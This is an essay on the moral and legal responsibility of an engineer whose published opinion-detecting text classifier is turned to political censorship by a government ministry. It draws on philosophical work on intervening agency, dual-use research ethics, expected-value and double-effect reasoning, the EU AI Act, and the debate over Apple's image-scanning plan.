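1. People directly control only their decisions and bodily movements. Stringer controls his finger when he shoots, and his lips and tongue when he talks to Omar.
2. A person who is responsible for such an act is also responsible for its result, if the act caused the result in roughly the way the person intended and foresaw.
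3. Blame extends to the result in the same way, if the person is to blame for the act because of the result he intended and foresaw.
4. Both the shot and the conversation caused Mouzone's death in the way Stringer intended and foresaw.

Omar is fully to blame as well, like each of two people who push a car over a cliff together. Blomberg rejects the "pie model", in which the more blame Omar gets, the less is left for Stringer, and cites critics of the model including the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, in *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985). If these critics are right, the ministry's guilt, however great, doesn't make the engineer any less guilty.

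Some philosophers object that Stringer cannot have caused a free action. Blomberg replies that ordinary dealings between people would then be hard to understand. When a tourist asks the way to the station and a passer-by answers, the question surely helped to cause the answer, even though the passer-by could have walked on.

Others object that the chain of events is too fragile. Omar might have seen a police car outside Mouzone's house and gone home, whereas a bullet can't be deterred. Blomberg concedes that people often make a chain more fragile, but he thinks fragility matters mainly because it makes the result harder to foresee. A murderer who kills with an absurdly complicated machine, any part of which could have jammed, is still responsible for the death. Blomberg's reply is convincing in the case of Stringer, who predicted Omar's behaviour correctly and for good reasons, but it doesn't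 support blaming someone who couldn't make such a prediction.

The argument assumes that people can be to blame for results that depend partly on luck. Without this assumption, Stringer would be to blame only for what he tried to do, whether or not Mouzone died. But that would be equally true of the shot and the conversation, so rejecting this assumption doesn't restore the special importance of Omar's choice.

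The example is a flawed test of the voluntary intervention principle. Blomberg believes that Stringer would go free in every legal system he knows of, and he blames the doctrine that a free and informed act breaks an earlier actor's moral connection to the harm. But under the conditions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the later actor breaks that connection only if the earlier one did not supply the motive, and Stringer gave Omar his. A defender of the principle could therefore accept that it doesn't excuse Stringer and still apply it to the ministry, because the ministry wanted to silence its critics before it had the classifier.

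The example is easy to repair. Suppose Omar already knows who the murderer is and wants revenge, and Stringer leaves a rifle where Omar will find it. Stringer now supplies only the means, as the engineer does. None of the four steps involves a motive, so the argument works as well as before.

The argument doesn't imply that the engineer is fully to blame in the published variant, because she did not intend the censorship. Blomberg finds it plausible that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another's wrongdoing is also to blame for it, though less than fully. Because the engineer took due care, she was neither reckless nor negligent, so nothing in his view would make her blameworthy. Her aims and precautions clear her. She would lose this defence if she had ignored an obvious danger, even though the ministry would have chosen just as freely.

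### The chance of harm through another person

Blomberg gives both of Stringer's acts the same chance of success, so that Omar's choice is the only difference between them. In practice, an enabling agent usually creates a smaller risk than the intervening agent, which might explain why the intervening agent seems worse.

Suppose that publishing the classifier creates a 10 per cent chance that the ministry will use it against opinions, and that such use carries a 60 per cent chance that an innocent person goes to prison. The engineer's risk is the product of the two:

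0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, or 6 per cent.

The ministry's act creates a 60 per cent risk. The engineer's act creates a smaller risk as long as it is uncertain whether the ministry will misuse the tool, because her risk is that 60 per cent multiplied by the probability of misuse, which is below one. If riskier conduct is worse, other things being equal, the ministry has acted worse than she has.

Bazargan-Forward accepts this reasoning as part of the explanation, but he also gives a counterexample with a third person, which he owes to a referee. Say that Ann does something that gives Carl a 95 per cent chance of acting and Ben a 5 per cent chance. If Carl acts, harm follows 95 per cent of the time. If Ben acts, it follows only 5 per cent of the time. Ann's risk has two parts:

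- through Carl, 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, or 90.25 per cent;
- through Ben, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent.

The article gives the chance of harm through Ben as 0.0025 per cent, apparently by adding a percentage sign to the decimal, but this slip doesn't affect the argument. If only one of the two men can act, Ann's total risk is 90.5 per cent. Suppose Ben is the one who acts, and the harm occurs. Ben took a 5 per cent risk and Ann took a far greater one, so comparing their risks cannot explain why his conduct might still seem worse than hers.

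This counterexample is more relevant to the published variant than it may seem, because an engineer who publishes a classifier enables everyone who downloads it. Suppose that 200 organisations do so, that each has a 1 per cent chance of turning it against opinions, and that each misuse has a 50 per cent chance of sending an innocent person to prison. The risk from any one download is then only half a per cent. If the organisations act independently, the chance of at least one wrongful imprisonment is

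1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent.

That is more than the 50 per cent risk that a ministry creates when it misuses the classifier. The figures are invented, and real governments copy one another, so their decisions would not be independent. But the example shows that the engineer cannot defend herself by saying that each user will probably behave well. She would need to argue that the other users' gains are worth the total risk.

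### Whether the ministry also wrongs the engineer

Since risk doesn't fully explain why an intervening agent seems worse, Bazargan-Forward looks for another reason. Most writers on the subject ask whether the intervening agent's choice makes the enabler's conduct less bad, but he asks whether using an enabler makes the intervening agent's conduct worse.

He calls a harm "agentially mediated" when it comes about through another person's agency, and he gives three conditions for this:

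1. The enabler's act significantly raises the probability that another person will voluntarily do something that causes the harm.
2. Without the enabler's act, the other person would not have done it and the harm would not have occurred.
3. The enabler knows both of these things, or is in a position to know them.

In his case "Race", a driver whose car is being repaired wants to take part in an illegal street race. A friend lends her his car, knowing why she wants it, and during the race she hits and seriously injures a pedestrian. In "Bulldozer 1", a construction company employee carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The friend knew about the race, while the employee only should have thought of vandals, but both satisfy the third condition.

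In "Bulldozer 2" there is no vandal. The employee forgets to lock the parking brake on a night when a gale is forecast, and the wind pushes the bulldozer into someone's property. In both cases he is careless, and an outside event turns his carelessness into damage he would much rather have avoided. The cases differ because nobody can have a claim against the wind, as they could against the vandal.

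Bazargan-Forward argues that the employee does have a claim against the vandal. By leaving the keys, he gave her an opportunity to steal the bulldozer but could not make her take it, whereas she can make him a contributor to the theft by driving off. Bazargan-Forward imagines the employee remembering the keys, checking a live security camera and seeing the vandal approach. At that moment he is at her mercy, because what she does next determines what his mistake leads to.

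If she takes the bulldozer and escapes, the owners of the damaged property can demand compensation from the employee, which they could not have done if she had walked past. She has used his mistake for a purpose he rejects and exposed him to their demands. She was already obliged not to steal the bulldozer, so she could have spared him this without giving up anything she was entitled to. Bazargan-Forward concludes that she wrongs the employee as well as the owners.

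The intervening agent's additional wrong to the enabler can affect what others may do to stop her. Suppose the only way to prevent some harm is to break the intervening agent's wrist, and the harm to the victims isn't quite serious enough to justify that. Preventing the wrong to the enabler as well could be enough to justify it. This doesn't reduce what the enabler owes. The employee still has to compensate the owners, and Bazargan-Forward explicitly leaves open whether another person's intervention makes an enabler's own conduct less bad.

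"Firearm Dump" is an awkward case for Bazargan-Forward's view. A lazy and reckless man gets rid of his gun collection by throwing it out of his car window in a high-crime area, and a criminal uses one of the guns for a murder. It sounds strange to say that the murderer has wronged this man. Bazargan-Forward answers that the murderer has wronged him, but that the man has no standing to complain because his complaint would be abjectly hypocritical. This explains why we don't want to hear the complaint. But if the wrong is real, it should also count when we decide how much force to use against the murderer, and it is hard to believe that we may treat the murderer more harshly for the sake of the man who threw away the guns.

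### An enabler who took due care

The friend, the employee and the man with the guns all acted wrongly before anyone else did anything. Bazargan-Forward's definition requires this, since it covers only enablers whose act is wrong because it risks enabling someone else's wrongdoing. In the published variant, the engineer took due care, so she falls outside the definition even if she meets the three numbered conditions. She may well meet them, since she could know that a government might misuse the classifier and still be right to publish it.

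Oddly, this argument could allow the careless employee to complain but not the careful engineer. The employee has a claim against the vandal because the vandal exposed him to demands for compensation. But if the engineer owes the blogger nothing, the ministry hasn't exposed her to any such demand, so the argument gives her no claim against the ministry.

Bazargan-Forward sensibly requires both that the intervening agent uses the enabler's act and that this use makes the enabler liable. Without the second requirement, the ministry would wrong the engineer merely by using her work for an end she rejects. That would avoid the earlier problem, but it would also let the publisher of a street map complain about every burglar who used it to find a house.

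It is better to ask whether the engineer might be liable without fault, like the owner of the dog that slipped a sound leash. If so, she would owe the blogger help only because of what the ministry did, and she would have a stronger complaint than the employee because she had done nothing wrong. If not, she can still condemn the ministry for what it did to the blogger, as anyone can.

The engineer could have avoided the problem by keeping the classifier to herself, but that would not matter. Bazargan-Forward compares an enabler to a woman who goes out for ice cream in a neighbourhood full of muggers, knowing that someone will very probably rob her. Her foresight doesn't make the robbery any less wrong. In the same way, an engineer who knows that some government may misuse her classifier doesn't give up her complaint by publishing it, provided that she does not want the misuse to happen.

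### A new purpose under the EU AI Act

Under European law, a later actor can take over responsibility in limited cases. Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for a high-risk system fall on its "provider", broadly the person or company that develops the system and puts it on the market. According to Article 25, someone who changes the intended purpose of an existing system can become its provider if the change makes the system high-risk.

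An employer who repurposes a general text classifier to filter job applications could become a provider in this way, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 25 requires only a change of purpose, so the employer need not have intended harm or recklessly risked it, as the second person must under Hart and Honoré's principle.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but she must still cooperate closely with the new provider, supply the necessary information, and give the technical access and other help that can reasonably be expected. These duties do not apply if she clearly specified that nobody was to change the system into a high-risk one.

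The article would rarely apply to the classifier case. The Act mainly covers systems marketed or used in the EU, along with some whose output is used there, so it does not cover a ministry elsewhere that screens its own citizens. It also excludes systems used exclusively for national security. Within the EU, the list of high-risk uses includes some police profiling but not the deletion of political posts in itself, so whether the article applies could depend on what the ministry did with the names. An engineer who publishes her classifier under a free and open-source licence is also exempt from most of the Act unless she offers it for a high-risk or otherwise regulated use, so she may have no provider's duties for the ministry to take over.

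Article 25 also does not yet impose duties on anyone who repurposes a system. It belongs to the rules on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

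Even where the article applies, it only reallocates duties under the Act and does not determine who is to blame or who should compensate the blogger. The original provider's remaining duties are to the new provider, so if a ministry in an EU country took over the classifier for a high-risk purpose, the engineer could have to help the ministry with its paperwork but would owe the blogger nothing under this article. One clear sentence in her documentation would release her from the duty to help the ministry. Morally, the sentence would count for less if she had good reason to expect the ministry to ignore it.

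## Foresight, due care and the weighing of benefit against misuse

The engineer's best defence is that she took due care. She has to show what she could foresee when she released the classifier and what she did about it. In a 2005 statement on biosecurity, the InterAcademy Panel, a network of science academies, asked scientists to always consider the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of their work. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reports that academies in more than 60 countries endorsed the statement, including its warning that a good conscience doesn't justify ignoring possible misuse.

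### Recklessness, negligence and innocence

Suppose three engineers each publish a policy-reading classifier, and a ministry turns each one against its critics. Ada has read that the ministry is looking for software to find supporters of a banned party, but she publishes at once because she wants to beat a competitor. Bea never asks who else might want a tool that finds opinions in text, although any competent colleague would have. Cleo consults outside experts and takes the precautions they suggest. The ministry then discovers that her classifier's scores happen to reveal a writer's dialect, and it uses them to pick out a minority.

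Ada is reckless because she knowingly took a serious risk without a good enough reason. Bea is negligent because she failed to foresee what she should have foreseen. Cleo is innocent, since nobody in her position could have predicted this use.

Foreseeing misuse doesn't by itself make someone reckless. A car maker knows that some robbers will use its cars to escape, but nobody blames it for selling cars. Ada would also have a defence if she had weighed the danger, taken precautions and still had strong reasons to publish.

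Negligence requires a standard of what people should foresee. CLIC's *professional liability*, a guide to Hong Kong law, describes a legal standard for professionals. They must normally perform as well as a reasonably competent person in the same role, and inexperience is generally no defence. If a question is beyond their competence, they should usually seek advice, refer the client to someone more experienced or decline the work. They don't need to know the latest research until that knowledge has become "fairly widespread" in the profession.

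These rules protect clients and patients, and the blogger is neither, but they are a useful model for judging Bea morally. Her training in statistics doesn't excuse her ignorance of politics, because she could have asked someone who knows the subject. The date of her release also matters, because she might be negligent if she had missed years of newspaper reports about political rules for Chinese chatbots by then, but not if she had only missed a single conference paper, such as Ball and Hackemann's.

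Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, considers a scientist whose published method someone else uses in an attack. He compares the scientist to a person who leaves a pile of stones somewhere, or who remarks that a certain kind of stone could go through a window. Either act is usually morally neutral. But if people nearby are looking for stones to throw at windows, and the scientist should have known it, Ehni thinks the scientist may be negligent and bear a low degree of moral responsibility, probably without legal consequences. A release that was once innocent could therefore become negligent after several governments have begun looking to buy classifiers.

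### How specific foresight must be

An engineer may know only that someone might misuse her classifier, or she may know that this ministry will. In a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke suggests that a person is responsible for the bad effect of someone else's later act if two conditions hold:

1. When she acts, she can reasonably foresee that the other person will bring about the effect.
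2. Her act gives the other person the means or the opportunity.

Uniacke uses "responsible" to mean that a person must take the effect into account beforehand and may have to answer for it afterwards. The person is culpable only if they have no justification or excuse.

Uniacke gives the example of a bartender who foresees, when he takes the job, that despite due care he will almost certainly serve someone who then drives drunk and may kill somebody. He can't know which customer it will be. Few people would say he must refuse the job, but he should learn to recognise drunkenness and stop serving people who show it. If a swaying customer puts car keys on the bar, the bartender knows that this particular customer is likely to drive drunk, and he has to refuse the next drink.

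How specifically an engineer can foresee misuse therefore affects what she has to do about it. If she knows only that some government may misuse her classifier, she can reasonably limit herself to general precautions, such as testing it for political misuse and leaving out features that mainly help a censor. If she knows that the ministry has drawn up a list of opinions, she should refuse to supply the ministry. But a specific risk can be less likely than a general one. She may be almost certain that one of several thousand unknown users will do harm, and only faintly suspect a customer she can name. In that case, the general risk may well deserve more of her attention.

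In the built-to-order variant, how much she foresees depends partly on how much she asks. She could ask who will write the policies, what happens to people whose posts the classifier flags, and whether the ministry has jailed its critics before. If she avoids these questions because she suspects the answers, her ignorance does not excuse her. If she sells updates, she also learns from her customer over time. If the customer asked support why the classifier misses jokes about the president, she would have specific knowledge of what had been a general worry.

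### What scientists owe

Some scientists believe they may decide what to research or publish without morally appraising its likely uses. Douglas (2014) calls this view "scientific isolationism" in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. Many of the academics interviewed for *Adopting Safe-by-Design in Science and Engineering Academia* held a similar view. Some valued knowledge regardless of its applications, and others feared that worrying about safety early would make researchers discard something useful.

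Lev and Keren (2025), in *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, reject the claim that science is too valuable for scientists to spend time addressing misuse. They argue that its benefits don't always outweigh its risks. Ehni reports another reply from the philosopher Hans Jonas, that scientists could claim freedom from restrictions while they only contemplated the world, but most modern science is inseparable from technology, so scientists have to answer for its consequences. An engineer who releases a working classifier has an even weaker claim to that freedom than a physicist who proposes a theory.

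If scientists must look ahead, their duty needs limits, because almost any harm has some connection with somebody's research. In *Taking due care* (2008), the bioethicist Frida Kuhlau and colleagues propose five criteria for the harm that life scientists must prevent. The harm must be:

1. within their professional responsibility;
2. within their professional capacity and ability to prevent;
3. reasonably foreseeable;
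4. proportionally greater than the benefits;
5. not more easily achieved by other means.

The classifier case plausibly meets the criterion of professional responsibility, since choosing how to release a tool is part of an engineer's job. She is most able to prevent the harm in the variant with updates. Whether she could foresee the harm depends on the facts already discussed, and judging proportion requires weighing the harm against the threats the classifier catches. Under the criterion about other means, she may have a duty to protect people whom only her classifier could find, but not those whom a keyword search would find anyway.

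Kuhlau and colleagues find it reasonable to expect life scientists to consider the possible negative implications of their research, protect access to sensitive material, technology and knowledge, and report activities of concern. They conclude that scientists are not responsible for preventing bioterrorism or responding to it. By analogy, the engineer should think about censorship in the ministry's country before she releases her classifier there, but she needn't end it. Kuhlau and colleagues associate scientists' responsibility with harm that is both foreseeable and "highly probable", which seems too lenient where the possible harm is enormous. It would be careless to ignore a 5 per cent chance that a government will imprison thousands of people, even though that is not a high probability.

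Ehni considers four candidate duties:

1. not to carry out a certain type of research;
2. to anticipate harmful applications systematically, in order to warn of them;
3. to inform public authorities of the dangers;
4. to keep dangerous results secret.

Ehni concludes that each is an imperfect duty in Kant's sense. A perfect duty, such as the duty not to make false promises, allows no exceptions for convenience, whereas an imperfect one, such as the duty to help others, leaves people to judge when and how to fulfil it. Ehni tests the rule "never stop research" by imagining that everyone followed it. Such a world is conceivable, so stopping is not a perfect duty. But rational people wouldn't want to live in it, because the research might harm them, so scientists have an imperfect duty to stop in some cases. He thinks a similar argument applies to withholding results, and that exploring dangers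 and informing the authorities can help prevent attacks.

Systematic anticipation is the easiest duty to fulfil in the classifier case. The engineer could spend an afternoon writing a list of forbidden opinions and testing how well her classifier enforces it. Abandoning the research would be hard to justify if the classifier prevents serious violence. Secrecy might mean withholding the model while still describing its weaknesses. The duty to inform public authorities rests on the assumption that they would oppose the misuse. Telling the ministry that her classifier could find dissidents would advertise that use. She should instead warn the people in danger. This fits *Startup Ethics*, which counts trying to prevent certain harms and trying to alert those at risk as part of engineers' duty to "do no harm".

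Codes of conduct ask for more ordinary precautions. The eight codes compared in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* advise life scientists to assess their projects routinely, modify them to reduce risks, report and document those risks, and protect sensitive material and data. An engineer who did all of this could still have to decide whether to release the classifier.

Seumas Miller, in his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's volume, proposes a "no means to harm" principle, under which people should not foreseeably provide others with the means to intentionally do great harm, even if they don't want the harm to happen. The principle assumes that the means really could be used to do great harm, and that the recipients will do that harm if they get the chance. Miller derives it from the more basic principle of doing no harm.

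If political persecution counts as great harm, the engineer clearly breaks this principle by supplying the ministry when she knows about its list. Miller's main examples are weapons of mass destruction, but in *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2018) he prefers a definition of dual use that also covers large-scale harm without weapons. A national system for jailing dissenters seems to fit that definition. The principle is harder to apply to a published classifier, because most people who download it will do no harm.

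Miller also allows exceptions. It is presumably permissible to give guns to the police so that they can defend themselves and others. But an exception requires a benefit that will actually occur, as his discussion of bird flu shows. Scientists in the United States and the Netherlands made a strain of the virus that spread easily between ferrets, which are a good model for humans. They could defend the work as a step towards vaccines, but Miller points out that this defence fails if the work is unlikely to produce any. Likewise, an engineer who defends her classifier by citing the threats it will catch should have evidence that it catches them.

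### Precaution, risk-benefit analysis and poor judges

The precautionary principle, in Uniacke's formulation, requires those who propose an activity to prove that it will not cause serious harm to the public or the environment. It applies when the activity has a suspected risk of such harm and experts disagree about that risk. *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology* reports that the German Ethics Council concluded that dual-use research of concern should be governed mainly by a precautionary principle. Researchers in this area often have too little data to compare risks and benefits convincingly.

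Taken literally, the principle would stop the engineer from ever publishing her classifier, because she can't prove that no government will misuse it. But she can't prove that withholding it is harmless either, since a threat it would have caught might end in a murder. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) warns that too little precaution makes institutions complicit in avoidable harm, while too much constrains research through fear or excessive control. It proposes that greater risks should justify stronger oversight or constraint. This is sensible, but to follow it the engineer must estimate the risk, which is already half of a risk-benefit analysis.

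In *Research Ethics*, Lev and Keren object to scientists using either the precautionary principle or risk-benefit analysis alone. The precautionary principle gives them little guidance about what to do. Risk-benefit analysis gives more, but scientists are prone to mistakes in it because of biases and gaps in their knowledge.

Research on judgement supports the second objection. The psychologist Michael Smithson, also writing in Rappert and Selgelid's volume, reports that experts and novices alike are overconfident in their predictions. When people are asked for a range with a 90 per cent chance of containing the right answer, the range they give typically contains it less than half the time. They do better when they judge a range that someone else proposes. People also underestimate the likelihood of events they haven't thought of. An engineer who lists spam, harassment and biased results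 as the dangers of her classifier will probably underestimate the chance of other dangers, which may include political censorship.

Lev and Keren therefore want scientists to share the task with others who are more likely to reach unbiased and comprehensive conclusions. In 2008, Ehni similarly recommended joint bodies of scientists and government officials, partly because he considered the responsibility too heavy for one person. Kuhlau's doctoral thesis, as described in Uppsala University's *Scientists have a responsibility for research that can be used to harm* (2013), proposed an "ethic of deliberation", with structures in which the people concerned can communicate and share responsibility.

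Sharing the decision also guards against the unilateralist's curse. When several scientists decide independently whether to release something, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Dual-use research is particularly susceptible to this, according to *What kinds of biosafety risks are associated with biotechnology research?*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum. Suppose five teams have built the same dangerous tool and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one team releases it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

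Engineers who build supervision tools can't assume that every government opposes censorship, the way biologists can usually assume that their own government doesn't want a terrorist attack. A review committee that included a ministry in favor of censorship would be worse than no committee. The engineer would do better to consult lawyers who defend journalists, or people from the countries where she expects to find users. They will still depend on her for the facts. If she doesn't mention that the classifier can detect irony, they will underestimate what a censor could do with it.

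### An expected-value calculation

In another chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's book, Thomas Douglas examines how scientists might calculate whether to take a risk. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Douglas's example, a scientist considers a project on influenza that has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5 per cent chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people. If she abandons the project, neither can happen. The expected value of going ahead is

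0.50 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 100,000 = −2,500 lives.

By this calculation, she should abandon the project, even though the vaccine is ten times as likely as the attack. In practice, as Douglas points out, someone else might produce the same knowledge, so a scientist usually has to compare two gambles, pursuing the project and abandoning it.

The same method works for the published classifier. The numbers below are invented. One unit stands for either one serious assault prevented or one year of wrongful imprisonment, which the example treats as equally important.

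- Benefit of release: 300 units, from threats that the classifier catches in time.
- Size of the harm: 2,000 units, if a government uses a classifier of this kind against opinions.
- Probability of that misuse with release: 30 per cent.
- Probability of that misuse without release: 20 per cent, because the government may obtain a similar tool elsewhere.

The release raises the probability of misuse by ten percentage points. Compared with withholding the classifier, its expected value is

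300 − (0.30 − 0.20) × 2,000 = 300 − 200 = +100 units.

On these numbers, she should release it. The following table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Calculation | Result | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 − 0.10 × 2,000 | +100 | Release |
| Benefit falls to 150 | 150 − 0.10 × 2,000 | −50 | Withhold |
| Harm rises to 4,000 | 300 − 0.10 × 4,000 | −100 | Withhold |
| Misuse with release rises to 40% | 300 − 0.20 × 2,000 | −100 | Withhold |
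| Misuse without release falls to 10% | 300 − 0.20 × 2,000 | −100 | Withhold |

A change in any of the four inputs can reverse the result, but the probabilities do so most easily. The benefit would have to fall by a third, or the harm rise by half, for the release to break even. An error of five percentage points in either probability would have the same effect, and nobody can estimate a government's future conduct that precisely. If the engineer knows only that her release raises the probability of misuse by between 5 and 25 percentage points, its expected value could be anywhere from +200 to −200.

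An engineer who wants to publish should also be suspicious of her estimate of the probability of misuse without release, because it is the estimate she is most tempted to inflate. If she persuades herself that the ministry would certainly get an equally good tool elsewhere, her calculation will show no added harm from release. Whether she is less to blame because someone else would have supplied the tool is a separate question.

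Douglas recommends looking for further options before accepting a choice between two. Suppose the engineer could give the classifier only to customers she has checked. This might lower the benefit to 240 units, since some small forums would go without, but raise the probability of misuse by only two percentage points. The expected value would be 240 − 0.02 × 2,000 = +200 units, twice that of open release, so an engineer who considered only whether to publish would miss the best option.

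Douglas considers several criticisms of this method. There may be no common scale for such different goods, and preventing an assault in one country may not compensate for a prison sentence in another. He suggests treating the result as an imperfect indicator and then considering what it leaves out. If the calculation is too laborious or too vulnerable to bias, a scientist can follow a simpler rule and still use expected value to judge which rules are good. If people ought to avoid large risks even when the average result is good, possible disasters can be given more weight than their probability implies.

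*Dual-use decision making* (Evans, 2015) criticises the usual practice of multiplying the size of harms and benefits by their likelihood for neglecting the social context in which people use a technology. In the classifier case, a volunteer moderator and a ministry get very different powers from the same download, because only the ministry has a police force. The engineer could include this difference in her estimate of the harm, but only if she considers who will use the classifier as well as how accurate it is.

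### Double effect

Many people believe that it matters whether someone intends a harm or merely foresees it. The doctrine of double effect makes this distinction part of a test for acts that have both good and bad effects. Uniacke gives its four conditions:

1. The act itself is morally good or at least indifferent.
2. The person doesn't intend the bad effect.
3. The act produces the good effect directly, and not by means of the bad effect.
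4. The good effect is desirable enough to compensate for the bad one.

Her example is a driver whose brakes fail on a hill. He swerves to avoid oncoming traffic and some children on a crossing, and foresees that he may kill a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. He is permitted to swerve because the pedestrian's death is not part of his plan and he would be glad to miss him. He would not be permitted to swerve towards a pedestrian just to save a dog.

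Uniacke doesn't regard dual-use dilemmas as typical cases of double effect. In typical cases, the bad effect is nearly certain and follows directly from the act, whereas misuse is often hard to predict and depends on another person. But she sees no reason in principle why the doctrine can't cover an effect that another person brings about.

The doctrine might permit a release that the calculation rules out, depending on how strictly one reads the compensation condition. In the last row of the table, the probability of misuse without release is only 10 per cent. The engineer expects 300 units of benefit and 400 of additional harm, so by the calculation she should withhold the classifier. She doesn't intend the harm, and the benefit doesn't depend on it. According to Uniacke, the compensation condition is not a verdict on the overall outcome, and an act can be permissible without being the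 right thing to do, all things considered. Preventing 300 assaults might then be enough to make the release permissible. *Gain-of-Function Research* requires the good effect to outweigh the bad, and on that stricter reading the doctrine also forbids the release.

Even on the lenient reading, the engineer has to avoid the bad effect if she can achieve the good one without it. If checking her customers would preserve most of the benefit, her lack of bad intentions doesn't justify making the classifier available to everyone.

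The doctrine can also forbid a release with positive expected value. Suppose the engineer wants the ministry to use its list because the flagged posts and resulting arrests will provide data that improve the detection of real threats. Suppose too that this improvement prevents far more harm than the arrests cause. The persecution is then her means of improving the classifier. Unlike the driver, who would be relieved to miss the pedestrian, she would be disappointed if the ministry changed its mind.

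Douglas shows that a calculation can include intentions if it gives unintended harm a lower weight. If the engineer counted such harm at half its size, the release in the last row would have a value of 300 − 0.5 × 400 = +100 units, and the conflict would disappear. To use the formula, she has to state how much her intentions matter, but she can't learn from it whether one half is the right weight. Uniacke's account gives some reason to doubt any large discount. She argues that people have a stronger duty to prevent harm when they themselves have supplied the means, so the engineer should perhaps worry more about this ministry's prisoners than about those of a government that never used her work.

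### The image scanner and Apple's plan

Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, computer scientists at Princeton University, foresaw in unusual detail how their own supervision tool could be repurposed. They wanted to help messaging services find images of child sexual abuse without reading everyone's messages. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so a service can't check images on its own servers as it normally would.

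*Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (2021) describes a possible way to detect known abuse images in encrypted messages, along with a working prototype. The service keeps a database of digital fingerprints of these images. The fingerprints change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture. When a user shares an image, the user's device and the service compare its fingerprint with the database through a cryptographic procedure. The service learns of a match, but otherwise learns nothing about the image. Users can't read the database, because access could help criminals avoid detection.

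This secrecy made the system easy to repurpose. A service could replace the database of abuse images with one of protest posters without its users noticing. Kulshrestha and Mayer published the design with a warning about this danger and called for more research on how to reduce it. They wrote in the Washington Post in August 2021 that they had not seen computer scientists warn against their own system in this way before. They also listed false matches and malicious users who could bring innocent people under suspicion among the system's problems.

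Shortly before Kulshrestha and Mayer were due to present the work at a conference, Apple announced a similar system for photos that customers upload to iCloud, its online storage service. They acknowledged that Apple also wanted to protect children and that its system was more efficient than theirs, but criticised the company for having few answers to the problems they had raised. They asked what would stop the Chinese government from demanding a search for pro-democracy material, and answered that nothing would except Apple's promise.

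Apple defended the plan by saying that it would refuse any government's demand to add other kinds of images, and that it had resisted earlier demands to weaken its customers' privacy. It also said that the database would contain only fingerprints that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied independently. An account would come to Apple's attention only after about 30 matches, and an employee would then check the images before the company reported anyone.

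These safeguards would have made secret misuse harder. A single government could not simply have added a protest poster to the database, and a reviewer might have noticed that the matching pictures showed no abuse. The safeguards offered less protection against a law that openly required Apple to search for something else, since the company would then have had to choose between keeping its promise and staying in a large market.

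Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, after protests from privacy groups and security researchers, and abandoned it in December 2022. In an August 2023 letter to a child-safety group, the company wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance", a reason close to the one its critics had given. Kulshrestha and Mayer were only two of many critics, so nobody can say how much their warning contributed to Apple's decision. There is also no public evidence that a censor has used their prototype.

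Their conduct compares well with the duties that Ehni and Kuhlau and colleagues describe. They anticipated misuse, identified the feature that made it possible and told the public. They also published instructions for a system they considered dangerous, and one could object to that. But secrecy would probably have prevented little, because Apple had developed its own version, and other researchers could not have examined the danger without a detailed design. The objection would be more serious if they had released a finished product that any messaging service could install.

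The policy-reading classifier is in one respect easier to repurpose than their scanner, because it can recognise an opinion in a sentence nobody has written before, while the scanner finds only copies of pictures already in its database. An engineer who knew of the 2021 debate about Apple would therefore have had good reason to foresee the same problem with a replaceable policy.

### What researchers write about misuse

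Such detailed warnings seem to be rare. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences. Only 15 per cent explained how the project related to a societal need, and 1 per cent discussed its negative potential. Most of the papers were not required to discuss either subject.

In 2020 the NeurIPS conference began to require a statement of each paper's broader impact, including possible harm. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues analysed a sample in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) and found that the statements varied in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all of that year's papers for *AI Ethics Statements* (2022) and concluded that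 such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance. By then NeurIPS had replaced the statement with a checklist. The harms in these studies also include bias and environmental damage, so the results don't show how many researchers had deliberate misuse in mind.

Kimberly Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists for *“That’s important, but...”* (2023). The interviewees generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so, mainly because they had no established method and felt pressure to publish quickly. *Ten simple rules for socially responsible science* describes similar obstacles across the sciences. Many researchers receive little or no training in how their work affects society and have an incentive to disregard anything that delays publication.

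These obstacles partly explain why Bea didn't ask who else might want her classifier, and they give universities and conferences a reason to change their rules. They are a weaker excuse than she might hope, because a common omission can still be unreasonable. A vague statement wouldn't help her much either. If she wrote that "malicious actors could misuse this technology" but took no precautions, she could no longer say that misuse had never occurred to her, and her critics could call her reckless instead of negligent.

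## Complicity, from general tools to systems built to order

An engineer who took due care when she published her classifier may be blameless for what a stranger does with it. But if she knows what a customer is doing and keeps helping, the charge against her is complicity, a wrongful contribution to a wrong committed mainly by someone else.

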